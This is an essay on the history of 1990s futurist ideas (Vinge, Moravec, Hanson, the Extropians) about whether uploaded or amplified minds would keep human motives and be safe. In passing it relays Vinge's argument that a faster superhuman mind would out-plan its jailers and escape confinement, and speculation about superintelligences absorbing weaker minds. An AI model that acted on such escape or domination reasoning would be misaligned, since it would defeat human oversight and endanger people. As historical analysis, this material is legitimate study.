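# The 1990s argument that uploads and amplified humans would inherit human motives

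## What did 1990s futurists mean by uploads, amplified humans and the singularity?

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a small circle of computer scientists, roboticists, philosophers and science-fiction writers tried to work out what would happen once minds smarter than people existed. Some expected engineers to design these minds from scratch. Others thought the minds might start out as people, either because someone had copied a human brain into a computer or because technology had raised a living person's intelligence. The argument that such minds would inherit human motives is that a mind that starts out as a person might go on wanting what people want: food, survival, an advantage over rivals, the company and welfare of others, and whatever its culture taught it to admire. This is a reconstruction, since nobody in the circle seems to have set out the whole argument. Vernor Vinge, Hans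 Moravec and Robin Hanson each wrote part of it, and they also gave some of the best reasons for doubting it.

### Vinge's singularity and the routes to it

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might wake up together with its users. The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that one could fairly call the user superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first three depend on better computer hardware, and based on the steady trend in hardware, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty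 years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge called the event the singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and our older models of the future stop working. He reasoned that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test them, while humans can run what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran those what-ifs much faster still would speed up progress by another such leap, and part of that progress would be making even better minds. Vinge took this idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines than itself and so set off an intelligence explosion. Vinge did not accept Good's hope that the machine would stay a docile tool. The word "singularity" was also older. The mathematician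 Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann using it in conversation, though Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary technical progress in mind.

The word "singularity" soon had more than one sense. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and other members of a technological-optimist movement called the Extropians, gives two. In the first, the singularity is the moment of fastest technical progress, which can happen only once because physical limits must eventually slow the growth. In the second, which the FAQ credits to Vinge, it is a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. The second sense is a problem for any claim about the motives of uploads or amplified humans, because such a claim is a forecast about the very period Vinge thought nobody could forecast.

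Vinge contrasted two of his routes, networks and interfaces, with building an artificial mind, and called them intelligence amplification, or IA. In its wider sense, the term covers any means of raising human intelligence beyond its natural range, including drugs, genetic changes and implants. Vinge thought amplification was very likely the easier route because it starts with a mind that already works, whereas AI researchers have to find out what a mind is and then build one. He also thought amplification had begun largely unnoticed, guessing that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

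Vinge's proposals for going further begin modestly. He wanted chess tournaments open to human-computer teams, and office software that would treat a working group as a kind of combined organism. He suggested a direct link into the brain for stroke victims, which he thought would be useful even at 100 bits per second. His most extreme proposal was to experiment on animal embryos, whose brains would develop with access to simulated neural structures from the start. It is not obvious where along this range a person with good tools becomes something else. Vinge had also hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but by the end of the paper he was not sure that it was.

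### Moravec's robot surgeon

An upload, which is not on Vinge's list, is a working computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. The best-known description came from Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose book *Mind Children* (1988) is named for the idea that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, presents the procedure as surgery on the reader.

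You lie in an operating room, fully conscious, with only your skull anaesthetised. Next to you is a computer powerful enough to run a human mind, but it has no program yet. A robot surgeon opens your skull and rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of your brain. The instruments scan the first few millimetres, mapping the chemistry in three dimensions and detecting the pulses between neurons. Using these measurements and a general understanding of human brain structure, the surgeon writes a program that models the scanned layer and starts it on a small part of the computer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue. You and the surgeon compare their outputs on a screen, and the surgeon adjusts the model until the outputs match almost perfectly.

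You then test the model yourself by pressing a button. While you hold it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand replace the layer's signals with the model's output, so a small part of your nervous system is briefly a simulation. You press, release and press again, and you should feel no difference. Once you are satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue, which no longer affects the rest of the brain. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. Each new model exchanges signals with the earlier ones and with whatever brain remains. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, the abandoned body dies, and after a moment of quiet and dark you open your eyes in a new body.

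In an alternative version, from Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the surgeon works in smaller steps, replacing clumps of about 100 neurons with simulations that tiny relays can switch in and out. Krieger and colleagues allowed a hundred billion neurons for the brain, which would make a billion clumps. Moravec did not mind if readers took this as a thought experiment, but he regarded it as a real and desirable possibility for the foreseeable future.

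He also offered gentler methods. One is a single high-resolution scan without surgery. Another connects the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to a computer that monitors the traffic, learns to imitate it, and takes over as the brain fades with age. In a third, you wear a computer through the prime of your life while it learns to predict everything you say and do, and it carries on in a mechanical body after your death. Moravec treated the choice of method as a matter of taste, but the methods copy different things. The surgeon copies tissue, while the wearable computer copies mostly outward behaviour, filled in with your genetic makeup and a general program of human mentality, so there is much less reason to think it would have your motives as well as your manner.

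Some early writers called the transfer "downloading". Krieger and colleagues explained that the Extropians preferred "uploading" because people on a network upload files to a larger computer, and nobody would willingly move into a machine with less room than a brain.

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match a human brain by starting with the retina, the part of the human nervous system that researchers understood best. A million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying about ten results a second, and a computer-vision program of the time needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. That makes a billion instructions per second for the retina. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons and 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10 trillion instructions per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that in a little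 over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The compromise looks arbitrary, but an error of a factor of ten shifts the date by only about seven years, because computing costs were falling a thousandfold every twenty years on his figures.

Vinge described an August 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's range of ten to forty years, while a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed. If the minority were right, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the human brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude.

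An amplified human is still one living person who changes by degrees and has one life to lose, whereas an upload is software once the transfer is over. Moravec's patient finds a control marked "speed", turns it up and thinks a thousand times faster. Someone can copy the program into a second machine, which creates two people with one past, store it on tape and restart it after a fatal accident, or send it to another planet by laser. The upload can also open and alter its own program, which no earlier human could do to a brain. Moravec held that all this leaves the person intact, because he identified a person with a pattern and a process rather than the matter that carries them. In his view, a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original until the two have lived apart long enough to become different people.

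### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge used the term weak superhumanity for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster than a human one. Speed alone did not impress him much, but he used it to argue that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman intelligence. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, two years of your planning would take about a minute of their time, and you would eventually find a way out. He guessed that a sped-up mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, where each week, at a million to one, is about 19,000 years for the mind.

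A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind from a human one. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight; he plainly thought it would not. By the same reasoning, a human mind that runs faster is still a human mind, and Vinge complained that many speculations about superintelligence imagined only that. He admitted that strong superhumanity was hard to describe, but thought its likely features included communication at bandwidths far beyond speech and parts of a self that could be copied and merged.

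By these definitions, Moravec's patient with the speed turned up is only weakly superhuman. Inherited motives are easiest to argue for in this case, because nothing about the mind has changed except its speed. But Moravec then described uploads that swap skills and merge their memories with other people's, until most of what each one remembers happened to somebody else. These uploads are very close to what Vinge meant by strongly superhuman. The layer-by-layer operation that preserves a person also makes it possible to turn that person into something else.

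### The Extropians and their archive

Many people who argued over these ideas met through the Extropians. Max More, originally Max O'Connor, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity. In 1988 he and a friend who wrote as Tom Morrow started a magazine, *Extropy*. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy, and More defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, energy, diversity and growth, among other things. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the Extropy Institute to 1990, its email list to 1991 and its first conferences to 1992. The members were transhumanists, who wanted people to use technology to go beyond the human condition, and most were libertarians. They called the intended result a posthuman, a being descended from humans but changed so much that "human" no longer describes it.

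The movement was never large. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who read the mailing list. The institute was an upstairs office in More's apartment. McClellan ranked Robin Hanson first among the magazine's thinkers, for proposing betting markets in ideas and for his theories of what would happen if uploading became real. Hanson later became an economist at George Mason University. Moravec also wrote for the magazine. The contents list in Neural's *Extropy n.2* shows that a 1993 issue carried an essay by him and one by More on technological self-transformation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, was still a teenager when he became a regular on the list. Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the list's members that September how their institute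 had begun, and the next year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

The written record of all this is incomplete. The list was private for its first five years, and Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that nobody could forward a post without its writer's permission. Public archiving began only when the list moved to a new server in July 1996. McFadzean (2002), in *ANNOUNCE*, described a complete archive from that month on, but Ziana Astralos (2002) warned list members that the archives occasionally missed a few messages. One surviving copy runs to December 31, 2002.

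At least some of the posts from 1991 to mid-1996 survived. More (1996), in *Extropians list archives*, said that he had almost all of them and would welcome a volunteer to collect permissions. Three years later Yudkowsky, who believed the posts were lost, compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, saying that he still had practically everything and believed at least a couple of other people did too. The public copies begin in July 1996, but a few earlier messages survive elsewhere, such as the list statistics that Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, forwarded to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list on cryptography and privacy.

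The magazine is better preserved than the mailing list. Reboil's wiki page *Extropy* counts 17 issues up to 1996 and points to an online collection. But the years missing from the list's archive include the months when Vinge's paper first circulated, so we can't read anything the Extropians said to one another about it there at the time. An objection that seems to first appear on the list in late 1996 may have been several years old by then.

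## Why would a mind made from a human brain keep human motives?

Moravec, Hanson and Vinge each supplied parts of this argument, mostly while trying to prove something else. Moravec wanted to show that a person could outlive a brain, and Hanson wanted to know how copyable workers would affect wages. An argument with four premises can be reconstructed from the three men's remarks, though none of them held all four without reservation.

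1. The structure of the brain carries a person's motives.
2. Copying a brain, or adding to it, leaves that structure in place.
3. Human motives include enough fellow-feeling to make such a mind safe for other people.
4. The motives survive later growth, self-editing and competition with other minds.

The premises about structure and copying imply only that the new mind starts out wanting what the person wanted. The premise about survival adds that it will keep wanting those things for the rest of its life. Such a mind could still be dangerous, as many people are. Its safety depends on the premise about fellow-feeling, which has the least support in the writing of the period.

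### Motives as part of the brain's structure

Anyone who took uploading seriously had to assume that a mind is something a brain does. Charles Platt put a version of this idea into his 1991 novel about uploading, *The Silicon Man*. *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), a collection of essays on uploaded minds, reprints the passage. In Platt's version, a mind is structure as well as content, so brain data without the structure is as useless as a videodisc without a player. On this view, a complete record of somebody's memories would have no motives until it ran on the right architecture.

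In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) reached a similar view by imagining gradual replacement. A brain on life support is linked electronically to rented robot bodies. As the grey matter fails, electronic parts take over its work, until nothing of the original body is left and the personality is "a pattern impressed on electronic hardware". Moravec wrote about personality, thoughts and awareness, and seems to have assumed that motives would carry over too. That is reasonable if the copy is accurate at every level. But wanting depends more on hormones and the state of the body than arithmetic does, so a copy could reproduce a person's thoughts without reproducing their motives.

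Moravec and the science-fiction author Frederik Pohl published a popular version of the argument in the magazine *OMNI*. *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993) describes a patient of nearly 90 with six months to live. Surgeons open the skull, computer specialists slide a comb with a hundred thousand tines between the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, and the patient goes home wearing a computer in a helmet. Over the following months the computer learns who the patient's friends are, what music the patient enjoys and what the last marital quarrel was about. By the end it "likes everything you like, worries about everything that worries you", and Pohl and Moravec conclude that it is you. They also admit that the connection doesn't directly reach some important regions, including the brainstem, which is an awkward gap because the brainstem helps to regulate arousal and other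 basic functions.

The claim that the structure stays in place in amplified humans comes from Vinge (1993). In his symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he thought amplification easier than AI because it starts with a mind that already works. Vinge was making a point about difficulty, but it bears on motives because whatever an engineer doesn't have to rebuild, including motives, stays as it was. He later took a similar view of uploads in an exchange on the Extropians' list with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He remarked that an upload which only runs faster would not become much greater within itself, and that even immortality would leave it within the limits of its "original blueprint".

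### Hanson's ported software

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), published in *Extropy*, is the most careful account of why copying might preserve a mind that nobody understands. Hanson supposed that designing an intelligent system from scratch would be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempted, which was his impression after nine years of AI research. In that case, computers as powerful as a brain might arrive well before anyone could program one to think.

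Researchers might learn to model small pieces of brain, such as a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells. Each piece has a limited number of internal states and ways to affect its neighbours. The researchers need only a good enough rule for how its state changes when its neighbours act on it. Hanson thought such rules must exist, because physics and biochemistry are finite and local and brain states are stable against small disturbances. Somebody then takes a particular brain apart, records every piece's state and connections, and runs the whole model on a computer. If the rules are good enough, the model should behave broadly like the original, though it won't reproduce every detail.

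Hanson compared uploading to porting software, which means moving a program to a new language or a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, as long as they know the language it is written in. Building an AI is more like writing a new program, which requires understanding what the program has to do. Hanson thought that people making an upload would need to understand the brain only at its lowest level of organisation.

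He didn't draw out what this means for motives, but it follows fairly directly that uploads inherit them by default. A translator who can't tell which lines of a program produce jealousy can't leave those lines out, so jealousy is copied along with patience and legal knowledge. The less the makers understand about how the mind works, the less they can choose which motives to keep. The designer of an artificial mind, by contrast, has to decide what it will want, or at least how it will come to want things.

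Someone who ports a program without understanding it can't tell a harmless error from a serious one, which weakens the comparison. Hanson expected early attempts at uploading to fail on details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions, and he thought most of these not-quite-uploads would go crazy or attempt suicide.

Hanson made a separate claim about amplified people in the time before uploads exist. He imagined extreme cyborgs whose biological brains and bodies were wrapped in computer agents, visual pre-processors and private banks of information. He thought these people would keep "the same sort of motivations and cognitive abilities" because nobody would understand the brain well enough to change it much. They would probably still be mortal. He compared adding these tools to the way evolution built the brain, mostly by leaving old systems alone and wrapping new modules around them.

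This is one of the period's most direct statements that amplified people would keep their motives. But the comparison with evolution is less reassuring than Hanson made it sound. The newer parts of the human brain left many of the older parts in place, yet humans pursue goals that no earlier primate had. An add-on could leave every old drive intact and still change which ones usually determine behavior. For example, if a cheap computer agent did all of a person's flattering and bargaining, that person might come to care about very different things without any brain surgery.

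Hanson's claims both depend on ignorance, since the upload keeps its motives because nobody can understand the program, and the cyborg keeps them because nobody can safely rewire the brain. These reasons hold only until people learn how to do so. Hanson thought the upload era would end when human-level AI became cheap enough, or when people learned enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify it substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off partial minds. He found it particularly hard to project beyond that point.

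He added that the era might seem long to fast uploads, but this doesn't make the protection last longer in calendar time. Fast uploads could also study brains quickly, and they would have much better material than any neuroscientist has had, since they could stop, copy and restart their subjects.

People could change an upload's values even without understanding how the brain works. Hanson pointed out that somebody might try crude means, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, and rerun the experiment from an identical starting point until something worked. He suspected that nobody would have to go so far, because ordinary human values are already varied and flexible. Given that variety, investors could choose to copy the people whose values suited them, which would shift the values of the whole population even if no individual mind changed. Ignorance of the brain therefore mainly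 prevents people from redesigning an upload, which is only one of the ways its motives could change.

### Fellow-feeling, and whether it would last

Vinge gives the premise about fellow-feeling its most hopeful treatment. He wrote that if people could have their most extravagant wishes about the singularity, humans would become their own successors, so that "whatever injustice occurs would be tempered by our knowledge of our roots". This is close to what the argument needs, but Vinge presented it as a wish rather than a prediction. It also relies on successors knowing their roots, which may not make them kind. A successor that remembers having been human might treat ordinary humans gently out of loyalty or nostalgia, but people who rise out of poverty remember their roots too, and not all of them become generous to the poor. Vinge also worried that growth would wear the feeling away, and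 that evolution had given humans a deadly view of competition.

*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes people who give up their legal status as humans and leave Earth to grow without limit. Moravec called them Ex-humans and predicted that they were "likely to remain humanly decent", asking why anyone would choose to become a psychopath. He also expected reputation to discourage cheating. A human can keep up personal relationships with about two hundred others, but a superintelligent being would have a memory like a credit bureau's, with room for billions. In a society of immortals with such memories, a cheat would find it hard to get another deal.

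Moravec's other reason was that a mind that keeps redesigning itself needs something stable to hold it together. He suggested that such a mind might split itself into a detailed design, which it changes often, and a constitution of general principles, which it rarely changes. Even a superhuman intelligence can't foresee all the effects of changing a basic rule of behaviour, so a prudent mind would keep rules that had worked for a long time. Human decency could survive as part of the constitution even as the rest of the mind changed.

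A decent person who could edit their own character would use their present values to decide what to change, and by those values, becoming a psychopath looks like a disaster. But this argument covers only changes that a mind makes on purpose and understands. Moravec also expected miscalculations and accidents, and he thought that constitutions would slowly evolve as the minds with more effective ones became more numerous, so an Ex-human who never chose to become less decent might still have less decent descendants.

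The argument from reputation has little to do with inheritance. Moravec expected similar prudence from automated companies that had broken away from Earth and had never been human. Reputation gives any long-lived trader a reason to behave well, but mostly towards others who are worth trading with, so it does little to protect an ordinary human with nothing to sell. In the same essay, Moravec expected larger minds to absorb neighbours that fell behind, and he thought this might routinely happen to people who waited too long before leaving Earth. He also wanted to banish the Ex-humans because transformed people with arbitrary power and little accountability might trample the planet by accident or on purpose, so he evidently didn't fully trust their decency.

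Hanson thought peace between uploads and ordinary people would depend mainly on shared institutions, and he didn't rely on inherited sympathy. When he considered whether uploads might seize everyone's property by force, he asked why short people don't rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. He answered partly that the blond people might be next, so nobody would be safe for long, and partly that some short people's best friends are tall. Because groups that live apart fight more often, he wanted uploads to live, work and trade among ordinary people, and he warned against treating them as property. He added in a footnote that a similar argument applies to any AI capable of wanting to revolt, so in his view a mind wouldn't need to come from a human brain to have a reason to keep the peace.

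Other explicit statements of the premise are hard to find. The fifteen posts selected from the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity on the Extropians' list deal with growth rates, computer speeds and what "singularity" means. None of them contains the claim that uploads would be safe because they would inherit human sympathy. Hanson's essay cites Ralph Merkle, who studied how to analyse large neural structures, but only on whether uploading is feasible in the near term. *Artificial Bodies*, by the uploading enthusiast Joe Strout, is about making the transfer comfortable for the patient. The premise may have seemed too obvious to state, or people may have been more interested in whether the procedure would work and whether they would survive it.

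### Four layers of human motive

The question is difficult partly because "human motives" can mean at least four things. Survival and bodily drives include hunger, sex, the fear of death and the need to have a body. Competitive drives include the desire for status, resources and victory over rivals. Social feelings include empathy, friendship and attachment to family. Values learned from culture include moral convictions, tastes and ideas about what makes a good life. This division doesn't come from any of these authors, but it helps in reading them because they often meant different kinds of motives when they wrote about what a mind would inherit.

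Hanson defined "values" most broadly, explaining in a footnote that he meant all preferences, desires, moral convictions and so on. His examples were resources, health, comfort, leisure, adventure and friendship, which he thought had once helped our ancestors to multiply. He guessed that the wish to have children might be the hardest value to change in an upload, even though children would be a poor investment for one. Under a definition this broad, it is very difficult for anyone to keep exactly the same values. People change their moral convictions all the time without any technology, so an upload that changed a few of its own over a thousand years would still be acting like a person.

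Moravec paid more attention than most to bodily drives. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he noted that a person floating in a sensory deprivation tank begins to hallucinate after about twelve hours, and concluded that an uploaded human would need at least the illusion of a body. He allowed 10^15 bits for the brain and a thousand times as much storage for the body and its surroundings. On those figures, nearly all the storage for a human would be used to keep a body-oriented mind sane, and an artificial mind of equal intelligence could do without it.

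A desire can also remain after the need for it is gone. Strout pointed out that an artificial body running on a fuel cell or nuclear power would not have to eat. But a faithful copy of the brain might still want to. Pohl and Moravec promised their patient the taste of wine, the buzz from a six-pack and incredible sex, all supplied as signals.

Elsewhere, Moravec focused on instincts from the distant past, which span bodily, competitive and social motives. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he suggested that our feelings about work probably evolved over 100,000 years of hunting and gathering. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he wondered whether crowded cities trigger old reflexes that once led a strong tribe to drive out or exterminate a weaker one. In a 1995 *Wired* interview with Platt, excerpted in an Elon University collection of predictions, he said that people have a Stone Age brain suited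 to villages of up to 200 relatives and friends.

If the human brain is fitted to life in a village, a faithful copy might care a great deal about its own circle and rather little about anyone else. The argument depends on the upload also caring about strangers, including those who think thousands of times more slowly and have nothing to offer it. People do sometimes feel for strangers, but much of that sympathy seems to come from moral teaching and institutions. Social instincts might therefore not be enough to make an upload safe without the influence of culture.

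Culture can also be passed on without copying brains. The publisher's description of Moravec's *Robot* (1999) quotes his expectation that intelligent machines would learn our skills and "share our goals and values". These machines would come from human work but would not be copies of particular people. An upload would get its culture as part of the brain, while a robot would have to learn it and could do so without ever having been hungry or afraid of the dark.

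Vinge wrote little about bodily drives on this subject. Competitiveness was the human trait that mattered most to his forecast. He thought it made the singularity inevitable if it was possible at all, since anyone who gave up an advance would only leave it to someone else. His hope about remembering our roots belongs mostly to the cultural layer. His worry about growth concerns a social feeling, the fellow-feeling a mind could have with the much smaller soul it used to be.

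The patient in *Souls in Silicon* has all four layers. The stored mind enjoys food and travel, does its old job better than any living person could, and can recall the batting averages of every Mets catcher since 1960. It feels a little compassion when it notices that its boss is getting old. It also finds its flesh-and-blood colleagues slow and dull, turns down the boss's offer of a permanent job, and leaves to explore Pluto. Pohl and Moravec present this as a happy ending, and nothing in the story suggests that the mind has lost any motives. Yet its extra speed has weakened some of its ties to people. Fellow-feeling may be more vulnerable to this than hunger or ambition, since it depends on other people being able to keep up.

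### Preserved, recognisable and benign

Even if every premise about copying and survival is true, people can easily confuse three conclusions, each of which can be true without the others. The first is that the new mind keeps the person's motives. The second is that an ordinary person who met it would recognise it as human. The third is that other people are safe around it.

Hanson's smallest uploads would still want a home and a garden, though an outside observer would find this hard to recognise. He calculated that a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could hold an upload's brain and move about 260 times faster than ours. It would use roughly 16 watts and glow in the air like Tinkerbell, or it might live underwater to keep cool. He thought many of these uploads would find comfort in tiny familiar-looking houses and trees, under an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day.

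Moravec briefly described the reverse case, in which a person's copies have their motives changed. He suggested that voters on Earth might let an emigrant leave behind one copy, altered to prefer staying, while an "emboldened edition" set out for space. Each copy would have the emigrant's memories and manners, and old friends would probably recognise both. But somebody would have changed how both copies felt about leaving, the question that mattered most to the original.

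A mind can also be perfectly human and dangerous. Hanson warned that if pirates stole even one copy of an upload, they might make millions more and use torture to force them into slave labour in secret. The pirates' motives are entirely human and don't come from a faulty brain simulation. A perfectly accurate upload of one of the pirates would have the same motives and think faster.

A mind can be benign without being human. Moravec thought that overcoming a human's inherited motives to keep them enslaved took force, indoctrination and constant vigilance, whereas engineers could build a robot that enjoyed serving. He expected laws built into robot companies to make them extraordinarily trustworthy. He therefore regarded inherited motives as an obstacle to control, even though he thought Ex-humans would stay decent. Someone who only wants to be safe might prefer his robots to his Ex-humans,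 but becoming an Ex-human would appeal more to anyone who wants to live forever.

An argument by Hal Finney, a programmer and regular on the Extropians' list, helps distinguish whether a mind is recognisable from whether it is benign. Finney was responding to the claim that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to insects. He pointed out that a butterfly copes quite well with humans by treating any large animal as a possible threat. It can predict the one thing it cares about without understanding anything else. By the same reasoning, ordinary people might still be able to tell whether an upload was dangerous long after they could no longer follow its thoughts. They might also recognise all its motives and still be right to keep their distance.

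Chalmers (2010) later argued in *The Singularity* that minds made by emulating or extending humans would probably have "the same basic values as their human sources". He thought their less basic values might shift with their circumstances. For example, the wish for self-preservation they share with humans could lead emulations to value emulations more than ordinary people do. He thought the risks might be smaller than with an entirely artificial mind, but he expected these minds to inherit human flaws too, and saw no guarantee that anyone's values would last as minds became far more intelligent.

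## Did Vinge think amplifying people was safer than building AI?

Near the end of the section on intelligence amplification in his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that he had hoped to find some clearly safer approaches to the singularity but had not. He was sure only that people should consider his proposals, since these might give them more options. One reason for his doubt was that an amplified person would inherit human motives, including a human attitude to competition. He thought a machine built from scratch might not have that attitude.

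Vinge made three separate claims about amplifying people. He called it easier than building AI, which is a claim about engineering. He also wrote that it allows "our participation", meaning that people would take part in the change as well as watch it happen. Finally, he had expected amplification to be safer, largely because it allowed participation, but he gave up that claim.

### Why amplification looked easier

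Vinge's main reason was that amplification starts with a mind that already works, but he also offered two ideas from biology as a "conjectural precedent". The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life as we know it began as an adjunct to more primitive life based on crystal growth. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which different organisms live together and benefit each other, is a great driving force in evolution.

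These precedents have different implications for someone who wants to keep human motives. Margulis's partners both benefit. In Cairns-Smith's story, the adjunct seems to have taken over, since the life we know is not made of crystals. If the computer is the adjunct and the person is the crystal, amplification might begin guided by human wants and end without them. Vinge used both ideas only to suggest that a new kind of life can grow out of an old one.

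Vinge asked only that people recognise that network and interface research contained something as profound, and potentially as wild, as AI. He did not want anyone to neglect AI research, and he expected each field to help the other.

The ease of amplification may even make it less safe. In September 1998 Vinge told the Extropians' list that it could "sneak up on us" from research that did not seem relevant to the public. Improving an interface doesn't require a theory of the mind, so researchers without one could amplify people quite far before anyone thought to worry.

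### From chess teams to embryos

Most of the projects on Vinge's list don't alter the brain. He wanted human-computer teams to tackle hill-climbing problems, in which a program looks for the best solution by making repeated small improvements. People can't picture the possible solutions when there are many variables, so he suggested displays and controls that would let a person's intuition guide the search. He also wanted portable interfaces and projects that combined artists' taste with computer graphics. He thought decision-support software behaved too much like an oracle, and that the user should guide the program as much as the program informs the user. In all these projects, human motives carry over because the person still supplies the purposes, while the machine adds speed, memory or search.

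Vinge thought group software might separate each member's expertise from "ego issues", so that people contributed what they knew without defending their status. This would provide human ability without some of the competitive drives that usually come with it. But he meant this only for working teams, and warned that in a political meeting the same automation would enforce the power of whoever made the rules. The warning is an early sign in the paper that amplifying a group can serve some of its members at the expense of the rest, but it is unfortunately missing from the version Vinge published in *Whole Earth Review* that winter.

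Vinge thought the Internet was moving faster than anything else on his list of ways to amplify human intelligence and might bring on the singularity first. One reason he gave was that the computer systems of 1993 would break down under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups where system administrators helped one another.

Vinge went further by proposing direct links to the nervous system. Researchers could already connect nerves to silicon, which he saw as a step towards better artificial limbs. A link into the optic trunk might carry about a million bits per second, 10,000 times the rate he thought would help stroke victims. But engineers would first have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a new channel while keeping the existing ones would be much harder,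 so he proposed the animal embryo experiments, because a grid of receivers might work if it were already there while the brain was forming.

A person with a good workstation is an ordinary person with a tool, so it makes sense to ask whether their motives have changed. An animal whose brain developed around simulated neural structures was never ordinary and has no earlier motives to keep. The argument that amplification leaves the mind's structure in place therefore does not really apply to that animal, or to a child amplified in the same way.

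### The hope Vinge gave up

Vinge conceded that some of his suggestions looked a little scary, and he gave specific reasons to doubt that amplification was safe. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individual humans creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge did not expand on this, but other parts of the paper strengthen the concern. He expected automation to leave truly productive work to a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity. He also expected smarter minds to make still smarter ones. If so, the first amplified people would be best placed to improve the amplifiers, and a small head start might become a very large one.

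Vinge also considered what these people would want. He wrote that humans have millions of years of "evolutionary baggage" that makes them see competition as deadly. He thought much of this deadliness might be unnecessary in a world where losers adopt the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. A shopkeeper who loses out to a chain can copy its methods or take a job there, but our feelings about losing come from ancestors who might have died after losing a fight over a waterhole.

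Vinge put the point about the elite next to the point about competition without connecting them, but together they make a stronger objection than either does alone. People in the modern world can survive losing partly because they can copy whatever beat them. If what beat them is a better brain, they can copy it only by getting the technology, which an elite could withhold. Amplifying a few people might therefore bring back something like the conditions in which deadly competition made sense, among people who still had the instincts for it.

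In what Vinge called the egalitarian view, the Internet would wake up "along with all mankind", so there would be no elite. But he thought people could see even this as a nightmare, and he cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which a group mind has absorbed the people of Earth. He gave no other argument. The fear is presumably about what happens to the members, even if the group mind isn't cruel to outsiders. Each member might bring ordinary human motives into the network and then find that they had very little effect on what it did.

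Vinge's text for *Whole Earth Review* and the essay's reprint in *The Transhumanist Reader*, a 2013 collection, both leave out the sentence about the nightmare and the credit to the reviewer. Anyone who knows the essay only from these versions will take the remark about the elite as Vinge's own and miss the objection to a networked humanity.

### Why a mind built from nothing might be kinder

Vinge wrote that a mind made *de novo*, or from nothing, might possibly turn out far kinder than an amplified human, whose "kernel" came from "fang and talon". A kernel is the core of a computer's operating system, which all the other programs depend on. The word suits an amplified human because, in this picture, the old drives keep running underneath the new parts. Hanson's cyborgs have the same arrangement, but he found it reassuring.

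The reasoning seems to be that humans are quick to treat rivals as mortal enemies because doing so often helped their ancestors leave more descendants. A designed mind has no such ancestors, so it would have this drive only if somebody put it there, on purpose or by accident. Vinge hedged this with "might" and "possibly", and did not claim that AI is the safer route.

One weakness is that a mind can lack hostility and still be dangerous. Vinge himself compared superintelligent machines to humans, who are not the tools of rabbits or robins. People have destroyed the homes of many rabbits and robins without feeling any hostility toward them. To be safe from a much more powerful mind, an ordinary person would need it to have some positive concern for them, and a mind built from nothing would not inherit that from evolution either. Humans inherited parental love and friendship as well as aggression,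 but in this passage Vinge considered only the inheritance he feared.

Another weakness is that competitive people would be designing the artificial mind, so the competitiveness Vinge feared inside an amplified person would also influence the machine's design. Vinge considered the proposal to write rules into a superhuman mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots, and thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less capable than one without them. Human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. A *de novo* mind might be benign if its makers had the time and incentive to make it so, but in Vinge's account, technological competition leaves them little of either.

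Moravec took this further at the same symposium, which NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in Westlake, Ohio, in March 1993. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), include notes by Marc Millis of NASA's Lewis Research Center on a workshop where Moravec spoke. Moravec assumed that superintelligent machines would keep a Darwinian drive to compete, left over from their human origins, because people design machines to dominate markets. If he was right, a machine could end up with something like a human's worst motive without having a human brain.

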